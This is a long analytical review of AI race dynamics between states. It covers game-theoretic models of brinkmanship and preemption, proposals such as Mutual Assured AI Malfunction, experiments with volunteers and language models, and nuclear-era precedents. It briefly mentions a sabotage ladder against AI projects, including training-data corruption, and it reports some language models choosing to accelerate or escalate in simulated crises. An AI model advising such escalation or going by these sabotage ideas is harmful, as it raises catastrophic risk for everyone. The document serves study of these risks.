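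The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, sets out a formal version. The risk of disaster rises for as long as a crisis lasts, and each state decides how long to hold on. Let w be what a state gains by prevailing, s what it loses by giving way, and d what it loses in a disaster. The state's resolve is the largest risk it would run if doing so were sure to make the other side yield:

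$$R = \frac{w+s}{w+d}$$

If prevailing is worth 1, giving way −1 and disaster −19, resolve is 10 percent, and it falls to 1 percent if disaster is worth −199.

A crisis happens only when the states are unsure which of them is more resolute. If they knew, the less resolute state would give way at the start, because it would have to back down eventually and waiting would only add risk. As the crisis goes on, each state learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one backs down or events get out of control.

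Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The bids are risks, and the state that quits first determines how much risk both have run. States usually stop far below their resolve. In Powell's main example, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. A state whose resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding on longer would make victory only somewhat more likely. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988), which uses an earlier model, found that a more resolute state can be less likely to prevail and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

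Leaders can practise brinkmanship without being reckless. Powell stresses that they may hate every increase in risk and still hate backing down more. A state's reluctance to take risks therefore doesn't prove that it is taking them on gradually rather than practising brinkmanship.

### Whether AI risk can serve as a threat

Powell gives two conditions under which his model may apply. Both states must regard some outcome as worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. An AI race easily meets the second condition. It meets the first only if both states would rather lose the race than suffer a catastrophe. As losing becomes nearly as bad for a state as catastrophe, the risk it will run rather than give in approaches 100 percent.

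Hendrycks and colleagues fear something similar. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable. By contrast, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Even where both conditions hold, an AI developer usually wants only the capability, and would choose an equally capable system with no risk if it could. Brinkmanship, in contrast, depends on the risk, because a state uses the shared danger to put pressure on its rival.

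Backing down also reduces risk less in an AI race than in a nuclear crisis, where the danger falls once one side gives way. A state that drops out of an AI race leaves its rival free to finish, and the rival's AI may still cause a catastrophe, though the rival has less reason to hurry. A state that speeds up to frighten its rival may also convince the rival that it is trying to win, which would lead the rival to speed up too.

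Gradual risk-taking differs less from brinkmanship when the same action brings both power and danger. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give the military balance almost no role, but *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk that leaders seem to have faced in some real crises. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, similarly models conventional weapons that change both the balance of power and the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. AI is more like these weapons than like the roulette box.

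Schelling also points out that a state can pose this kind of threat through actions it takes for other reasons, and may not realise it is doing so. A state that develops AI for its own benefit could therefore frighten its rival without meaning to. The laggard in Stafford and Trager's bargain comes closer to deliberate brinkmanship, because the leader keeps sharing knowledge partly because the laggard could restart a dangerous race.

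### When a worse disaster does not slow the race

In Powell's model, a worse disaster makes states less willing to run risks. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, the size of the disaster has no effect on when states deploy AGI.

Two states in the model are already racing and can deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost of I. With probability π the AGI works as intended, and the winner gets a benefit of V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth:

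$$\text{Deploy first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Wait: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The loss from a disaster, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. A state should deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 50 percent, I is 1 and V is 12. If each state would lose 20 in a disaster, a state expects to lose 5 by deploying and 10 by waiting. If each would lose 200, it expects to lose 95 by deploying and 100 by waiting. Deploying is better by 5 in either case, though both states would be better off if neither deployed.

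Tan calls this situation the suicide region. A state in it deploys AGI despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. With these numbers, states deploy once AGI is worth more than 2 to the winner, but deploying first brings an expected gain only above 22 when D is 20, or above 202 when D is 200. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a shorter version of the argument, whose conclusion is that the prospect of mutual destruction no longer deters anyone.

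This result depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster. If one state waits, its rival deploys a system that is equally likely to go wrong. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability q, and that each state gets 0 if neither deploys. Deploying first is then better only if

$$\pi V - I > (1-q)(1-\pi)D$$

With the same numbers, if a disaster would mean a loss of 20, a state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If the loss would be 200, the threshold rises to 95 percent. So even a little doubt about whether the rival will deploy makes the size of the disaster matter again. When q is 1, the formula gives Tan's race. When q is 0, it gives the nuclear standoff he contrasts with that race, where a state that does not strike survives and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

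The rival's system may also be safer or less safe than the state's. If waiting would let the rival raise its chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, a state should wait whenever the loss from a disaster would exceed 50. If the rival's chance is only 40 percent, deploying first becomes more attractive the worse a disaster would be. Tan includes this last case and finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, who say they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

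Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default and a state can no longer deter it. For the same reason, haste no longer had a downside in RAND's game once one country had accelerated. The assumption may be realistic in the last days of a race, but a slide begins much earlier, when neither state knows what the other will do next.

Tan's remedies change what the winner gets or pays. One is to share the benefits of AGI. With the numbers above and a loss of 20 from a disaster, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the benefits for the states to wait as long as would be best for both. Another is to require a developer to deposit twice what each state would lose in a disaster. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could afford the full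 deposit, though a smaller one would still help. Two great powers would also need an authority that could make them pay.

### Two views of where the escalation leads

In Tan's model, states can only deploy or wait. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that feared losing would attack its rival's project. It would have reason to, because the rival's superintelligence would threaten that state whether or not the rival kept control of the system. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

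Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying. The next rung is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally attacks on other targets. A state could bury its data centres, but they would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and insiders could still get in. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend agreeing in advance on what each rung means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that states don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

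Threats on the lower rungs avoid the credibility problem of nuclear threats, because a state can sabotage a computer without destroying itself. Higher up, a threat to strike a data centre with missiles is partly brinkmanship, because neither side could be sure that the fighting would stop afterwards. Powell's model suggests that the danger would be greatest if each side doubted the other's willingness to go on. Hendrycks and colleagues want that willingness to be common knowledge. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that mutual hacking makes the system more fragile and that mistrust hinders verification.

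Gradual risk-taking poses a particular problem for this kind of deterrence. An obvious bid for superintelligence might provoke an attack, but a state could also reach superintelligence through improvements that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of an attack as a reason not to race at all. The title alludes to proposals for a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman adopt two assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that these assumptions lead to three dangers,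 which a state would have to survive one after another.

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not escalate. It would hold back if it hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race. It would also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Finally, it might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
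- **Loss of control.** Only a very sudden leap in capability would give one state such an advantage, because rivals could copy or stop a slower advance. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies. A race would make this worse, because it requires speed and secrecy.

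Katzke and Futerman argue that verification need not be perfect for states to hold back from racing. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same.

Another example requires far more trust. The United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too. The example leaves out war and the domestic danger, and including them would lower the required confidence. Still, the difference between 11 and 90 percent shows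 how much the case for imperfect verification depends on the size of the dangers.

The two proposals overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman think fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections. The two groups disagree about whether an agreement could work without a threat of force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break an agreement that lacks one, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put cooperation first but leave room for carefully designed deterrence.

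Both proposals work best if a superintelligence project is easy to distinguish from ordinary AI development. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. It would also be harder if superintelligence grew out of ordinary commercial models by small improvements, because neither inspectors nor saboteurs would know at what point to step in.

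### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about how rivals behave. The column on preemption refers to Tan's model.

| | Gradual slide | Race to the bottom | Brinkmanship | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of steps** | Small, each close to the last | Any size, including one large cut in safety | Large enough for the rival to notice | One large step when AGI is ready |
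| **Replies to the rival** | Steps follow the rival's steps, or the expectation of them | In a prisoner's dilemma, a state cuts corners even if its rival is careful | Each side raises the risk until one yields | A state hurries when its rival seems close to deploying |
| **After an accident** | States retreat if they learn that the costs are higher and can still undo their steps | States retreat only if the new estimate changes their best choice | States become less resolute, so one yields sooner | States do not slow down unless the prize or the penalties change |
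| **Effect of a clear limit** | States stop below it if crossing it brings a jump in danger | Little, unless someone enforces it or the danger beyond it outweighs the gain | The threat loses force | Little once deployment is possible |

A clear limit weakens brinkmanship because the threat Schelling describes depends on nobody knowing exactly where the danger begins. If the limit were known, a state could go right up to it safely, and its rival would have no reason to fear an accident.

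Some of these observations are better evidence than others. Two states that take risky steps at about the same time may be responding to the same scientific discovery rather than to each other. If neither retreats after an accident, they may be on a slippery slope whose steps can't be reversed, but they may also be in a race to the bottom or in Tan's suicide region. If one state slows down after an accident while its rival keeps racing and the prize has not changed, its behavior is harder to reconcile with Tan's model.

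Secrecy helps distinguish a slide from brinkmanship. A state that wants to frighten its rival has to let the rival see the danger, so a state that hides its skipped safety tests is probably not using them as a threat.

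## Experiments with people and simulated contests

Governments rarely explain why they skipped a precaution, so it is hard to tell from the record whether they were responding to a rival. Researchers have given similar choices to paid volunteers, language models and people playing governments. None of these players answers to voters or commands an army, and they have little at stake. But the researchers can see every move, including the secret ones, and in the more controlled designs they can change one condition and keep the rest the same.

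### A race between paired volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, comes closest to testing whether people slide gradually into taking risks. The researchers recruited 471 people in 2024 and 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company.

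In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each then saw the other's choice and who was ahead. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the players didn't know which round would be the last.

Each round paid both players 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 points if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money players could win came from the prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever finished ahead and was split if they tied. Everyone who finished also got a £2 fee.

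Unsafe moves carried a risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the rival.

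These rules make a small step very tempting. The table shows the average number of points a player earns in a nine-round race, which is the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 27 |
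| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 7 |

In the 60 percent group, a player who always chose Unsafe against a careful rival would do worse than by staying Safe. But a single Unsafe move wins by half a step, at a risk of less than 7 percent, and raises average earnings from 59 to 103 points. The rival can then win by making two Unsafe moves, and the first player by making three. Each extra Unsafe move raises the earnings of the player who makes it, but if both keep adding them until the end, each is left with 27 points instead of 59. In the 10 percent group, the same escalation would not leave the players worse off, because they earn slightly more when both always choose Unsafe than when both stay Safe.

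After the first round, players chose Unsafe an average of 64 percent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent in each of the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction in advance that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people who were more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often. To measure that willingness, they asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

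The 10 percent group was more reckless than the others, but this is weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

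### Following the rival and falling behind

The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. In the main analysis, a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70 percent chance if the opponent had just chosen it. A gradual slide requires this kind of link between one side's risky step and the other's next one.

The estimated strength of the link depends on the method. For a player whose own last move was Safe, a more detailed version of the main analysis puts the rise at 50 to 65 percent. The analysis the researchers planned before collecting data, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, puts it at 50 to 57 percent and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the players were matched at random, so any recklessness two partners shared probably came from playing each other, and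 the planned analysis may therefore understate the effect.

Early choices mattered less. Players who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later (57 percent versus 50), but the difference shrinks and becomes statistically doubtful once the analysis includes the moves in between. Players also did not seem to form a habit. Their own previous move made almost no difference in the main analysis, and in the planned analysis, those who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

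The experiment does not test whether people grow bolder after lucky escapes, as managers did before the *Challenger* accident. The computer did not draw for a setback until the end of the race, so players never had the chance to learn from a risk that had passed without harm.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the data justify. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had about a 57 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, compared with 50 percent for one who was level. That difference is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates point the other way, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more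 often, though this too could be chance. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they describe the results as exploratory.

Players who were behind also had a reason for recklessness that states would not have. A loser could not suffer a setback, so an Unsafe move carried no risk for a player who was going to lose anyway. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, the lagging state risks disaster if it gambles.

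Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategies earn the most. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent, it is to open with Safe and then copy. Two copiers who both open with Unsafe never choose Safe, so the first move can determine the rest of the race. The model fits the data best when players only loosely follow success and often change strategy at random, which suggests that real players were much less consistent than these strategies.

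The finding about the opponent's last move is the one most likely to carry over to a race between states, because the players followed each other even with only a few pounds at stake and no history of hostility. But they could see exactly what their rival had done, while a government often has to guess. The experiment also cannot show whether people hold back when their recklessness could ruin both sides, because each player's risks threatened only that player.

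### A disaster with an unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an earlier series of experiments on shared disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), students played in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents and ten worth a euro, and could keep them or give them to the group. Every chip given returned 5 cents to each player. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips in total, disaster struck and each player lost €15. With equal shares, each player would give 15 chips, worth €6 in total, to avoid that loss.

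A player who knows that the threshold is exactly 150 and expects the others to give their share does best by doing the same. Holding back five €1 chips would save €5 but cause a loss of €15. This makes it a coordination game, and most groups reached the threshold. Most also reached it when players knew only that the disaster would cost each of them between €10 and €20.

In another version, the players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the player who gave the chip, who also got 5 cents back, but the chip cost that player €1. To the whole group, it was worth €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and the groups nearly always failed. The players could announce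 in advance how much they meant to give, but these pledges were not binding, and they gave less than they had announced.

Barrett and Dannenberg followed this up in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), which gave groups ranges of different widths. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow but almost always crossed the threshold when it was wide. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the switch should come at a width of about 16 chips, because a euro chip pays for itself only when the range is narrower than that. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore leave each player with the same reason to hold back.

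For AI, this suggests that better estimates of where the danger begins may do little for cooperation until they are quite precise. Current estimates are nowhere near that precise, so the unfavourable version of the game is closer to the AI case. The finding also fits the prediction that states taking on risk gradually will stop below a clear limit if crossing it sharply increases the danger.

The experiments were about climate policy, however, and several things change when the players are two states in a race:

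- Each of two states bears half of a shared loss, while each of ten players bears a tenth. Free riding should tempt two states less, and each can more easily see who is at fault.
- Nobody in the climate game wins anything by giving less than the others, apart from the chips they keep. A state that takes more risks than its rival may also win the race, which makes restraint harder.
- In the climate game everyone gives once, and the disaster then either happens or does not. Two states choose again and again, so they can punish each other for cheating, but they can also follow each other down the slope.

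The first and third of these give two states some chances that ten students didn't have. But the experiments leave out the prize for winning, which is the main reason to expect an AI race. They are good evidence that people cooperate much less when they don't know where a threshold is, but they don't show how often two rival states would fail.

### Language models as ministers

Language models are cheap to test and can play thousands of games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, the model plays the defence minister of a medium-sized state whose laboratories are already flying strike drones that can kill without human approval. It must choose between accepting verifiable limits and accelerating, while its counterpart in a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose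 to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that was best for the two sides together. In Chicken, the third game, each side wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but if neither gives way, both get their worst outcome. Cobben and colleagues use it to represent brinkmanship.

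| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

The differences between models matter more than the averages. In the same 490 prisoner's dilemmas, one model showed restraint almost every time and another almost never, so the result depends mostly on how a company trained its model. Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly as game theory predicts, racing in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. But five of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, the reverse of what theory predicts for self-interested players. These models are therefore not choosing by calculating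 what each side would gain.

Wording also made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the jointly best action about 11 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models raced in about 91 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. A minister who asks a model for advice might therefore get a different answer depending on whether the briefing describes a war or only lists payoffs.

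Cobben and colleagues also tested ways of encouraging cooperation by telling six of the models that the two sides could exchange messages, sign contracts or follow the advice of a trusted mediator. The mediator helped most, raising the share of jointly best choices across all the games by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, contracts and messages backfired. Models that predicted the other side would give way often stood firm, and the share of games in which neither gave way rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. The mediation result is hard to apply to states, because the models were simply told that a trusted mediator existed, while the United States and China would first have to find one.

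Each of these games consists of a single choice, so *GT-HarmBench* can't show a slide either. *AI as Strategist*, a 2026 RAND publication, draws on experiments in which AI agents make strategy and can respond to each other. It describes agents trading dozens of moves a day as they probe for an advantage. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into an exchange of moves that escalated toward conflict. If the same happened between governments that had handed such decisions to AI, officials might be unable to follow the exchange quickly enough to stop it.

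Other simulations have ended more peacefully. In a wargame described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. The organisers expected escalation because of earlier studies, but the states carried out nuclear demonstrations without going to war. The organisers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, without any demonstrations. The players chose their own aims in both runs, so neither run shows what a model would do for a government that had ordered it to win.

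These results are poor evidence about how human leaders behave because they vary so much between models and between sets of instructions. They are better evidence about the advice leaders might get from these models, but even then they go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months. Two of the 15 models in *GT-HarmBench* were withdrawn before Cobben and colleagues could test them again.

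### People playing governments

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but come closer to the variety of choices that governments have. The best documented one on AI is Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of the three people who ran 43 sessions of the game between September 2020 and July 2024.

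A typical session has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing states (usually the United States and China) and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team invents up to two political actions and decides how to divide its research effort, and it can keep either of these secret. The facilitator then works out the consequences, partly by rolling dice. The game ends around when at least one team can deploy an AI powerful enough to transform society, and another dice roll determines whether that AI is safe.

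Races developed in most sessions, sometimes between companies alone but more often between state-backed companies. The global stability score typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Even when governments acted firmly on safety early on, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals later. Companies close to the finish tended to leave safety until the very end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

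In almost every session, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option of delaying for safety. No team ever chose to delay, though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

However, a game makes stopping look worse than it would in real life. Players want to see how the story ends, the session is nearly over, and they can simply go home if the dice go against them. A real government would have to live with the result, but it might also lose an election or a war by waiting. It isn't clear which of these differences is larger, so the result is a warning about how people behave at the end of a race, not a forecast.

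Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The rules may have encouraged cheating, since the facilitator indicated how easy it would be to defect and then asked each team in private whether it wanted to comply or defect. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting. The best outcomes came when the players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on thorough verification.

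In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears losing to do the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that building up military force could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams had to arm in public but could prepare cyberattacks in secret. This is compatible with the models in which hidden progress makes restraint harder to keep up.

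The facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have steered the stories. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they report their findings mostly in phrases such as "in quite a few games", without a count. Some results also follow from the design. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and built the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early. It is therefore no surprise that governments fell behind. The finding that no team delayed deployment is stronger, because the players were free to delay it.

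A session in Paris shows how far a facilitator's judgement can shape the outcome. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The session is evidence that people playing American officials would take such a step, but not that China would respond by invading, because the moderator decided that the risk had risen.

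The mix of players is another weakness. Most came from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators found that many were less comfortable playing China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. That may be a reasonable guess, but these sessions can't test it.

RAND has run exercises on the narrower question of what the American government should do once AGI seems close. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. That fits RAND's race model, but participants who already favoured a hard line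 may have been readier to believe in the advantage, so the exercise can't show whether the belief or the hard line came first.

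## The nuclear record: risks that states accepted step by step

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments taking on a danger they could not measure beforehand. Enough records have been declassified to examine whether each step responded to a rival's, whether leaders knew the risk, and whether anyone later reversed the step. If the nuclear powers were on a gradual slide, they should have responded to or anticipated each other's steps and reversed few of their own.

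### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

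Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that a runaway fire was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the argument as a balance between heating and cooling. Fusion heats the air, while fast electrons cool it by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two co-workers wrote up the calculation using a "safety factor":

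$$S = \frac{\text{rate at which the hot air loses energy}}{\text{rate at which fusion adds energy}}$$

The fire can spread only if S is below 1, meaning that the burning air gains more energy than it loses. They found that S falls as the temperature rises but stays above 1 for the bombs then planned. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate based on the full size of the nuclei. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the rate in the early 1950s and found that it was lower than assumed.

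Accounts differ on how sure the scientists were when they tested the bomb in July 1945. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, as evidence that they already knew ignition was impossible. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes the claim that the question was still open at the time of the test. Wiescher and Langanke think the scientists could not rule out ignition without measurements. But if the wartime calculations overstated the danger as much as the 1946 version did, the missing measurements mattered less than the chance that everyone had overlooked some other process.

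That chance is hard to reconcile with Compton's reported limit of three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question is whether the physicists had chosen the right model. If there was a 1 percent chance that they had not, the total risk would stay below three in a million only if the chance of ignition under a wrong model was less than about 1 in 3,300. Ord credits the team for checking at all, but points out that secrecy prevented outside review and that the checkers wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a separate group could have argued against going ahead.

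Fear of a rival started the project. Otto Frisch, whose memorandum with Rudolf Peierls launched the British programme, later said that German scientists had very probably had the same idea. The German programme never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, although signs of American work sped it up a little. The fear resembled the false suspicion that led to the skipped tests in the opening example. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the test in July was not a response to any German step. By then the United States wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

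The same fear is also said to have restrained Germany. Polborn cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that Hitler disliked the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. The longer passage in Ord is weaker evidence of restraint, because Hitler already saw little profit in the project and joked that scientists might set the globe on fire long after his death.

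### Castle Bravo

The next race was with the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr had proposed preventing it by making the Soviets partners in the bomb. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks the offer would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953.

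On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a more practical design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 6 and thought 4 to 8 possible, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would take almost no part in the reaction, but it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the lithium-6 content at 40 percent, so the designers had discounted most of the lithium in the fuel.

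Ord uses this mistake to question the ignition calculation, because the Bravo designers had more time and knew more about fusion than the physicists who studied ignition. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Bravo figure of 6 megatons was a best guess, whereas those physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. Still, the designers' upper limit of 8 megatons was also meant to be a cautious estimate, and the explosion was nearly twice that size.

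The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified records, describes the test's consequences. The United States evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. Fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. Protests spread around the world, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

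On 30 April the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on nuclear testing. They believed the United States was ahead and feared that the Soviet Union would break a moratorium to catch up. They already knew what a miscalculated test could do, but the series continued to a sixth explosion in mid-May.

Bravo also shows how an accident can make a dangerous technology more attractive. The designers learned something useful from their mistake, and lithium-7 became the main ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs, while islanders and fishermen suffered much of the harm. A government that counts mainly its own losses may conclude from such an accident that it should continue.

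### Permission to fire without the president

A president who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons might die in a surprise attack before giving the order. Dwight Eisenhower's answer was to give senior commanders permission in advance, known as predelegation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) gives the sequence:

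- **March 1956:** Eisenhower asked for a general policy on advance permission.
- **Late 1956:** He allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.
- **May 1957:** He approved wider guidelines, which covered retaliation for an attack on the United States and the defence of American forces abroad.
- **Late 1959:** He approved instructions for the commanders of the Atlantic and European forces and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

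Eisenhower had asked for the general policy before he gave the first permission, so the sequence may have been a plan carried out in stages. It resembles a slippery slope because he began with weapons that would explode high in the air and ended with retaliation against the Soviet Union, but nothing in it shows that the first permission made him more willing to grant the others.

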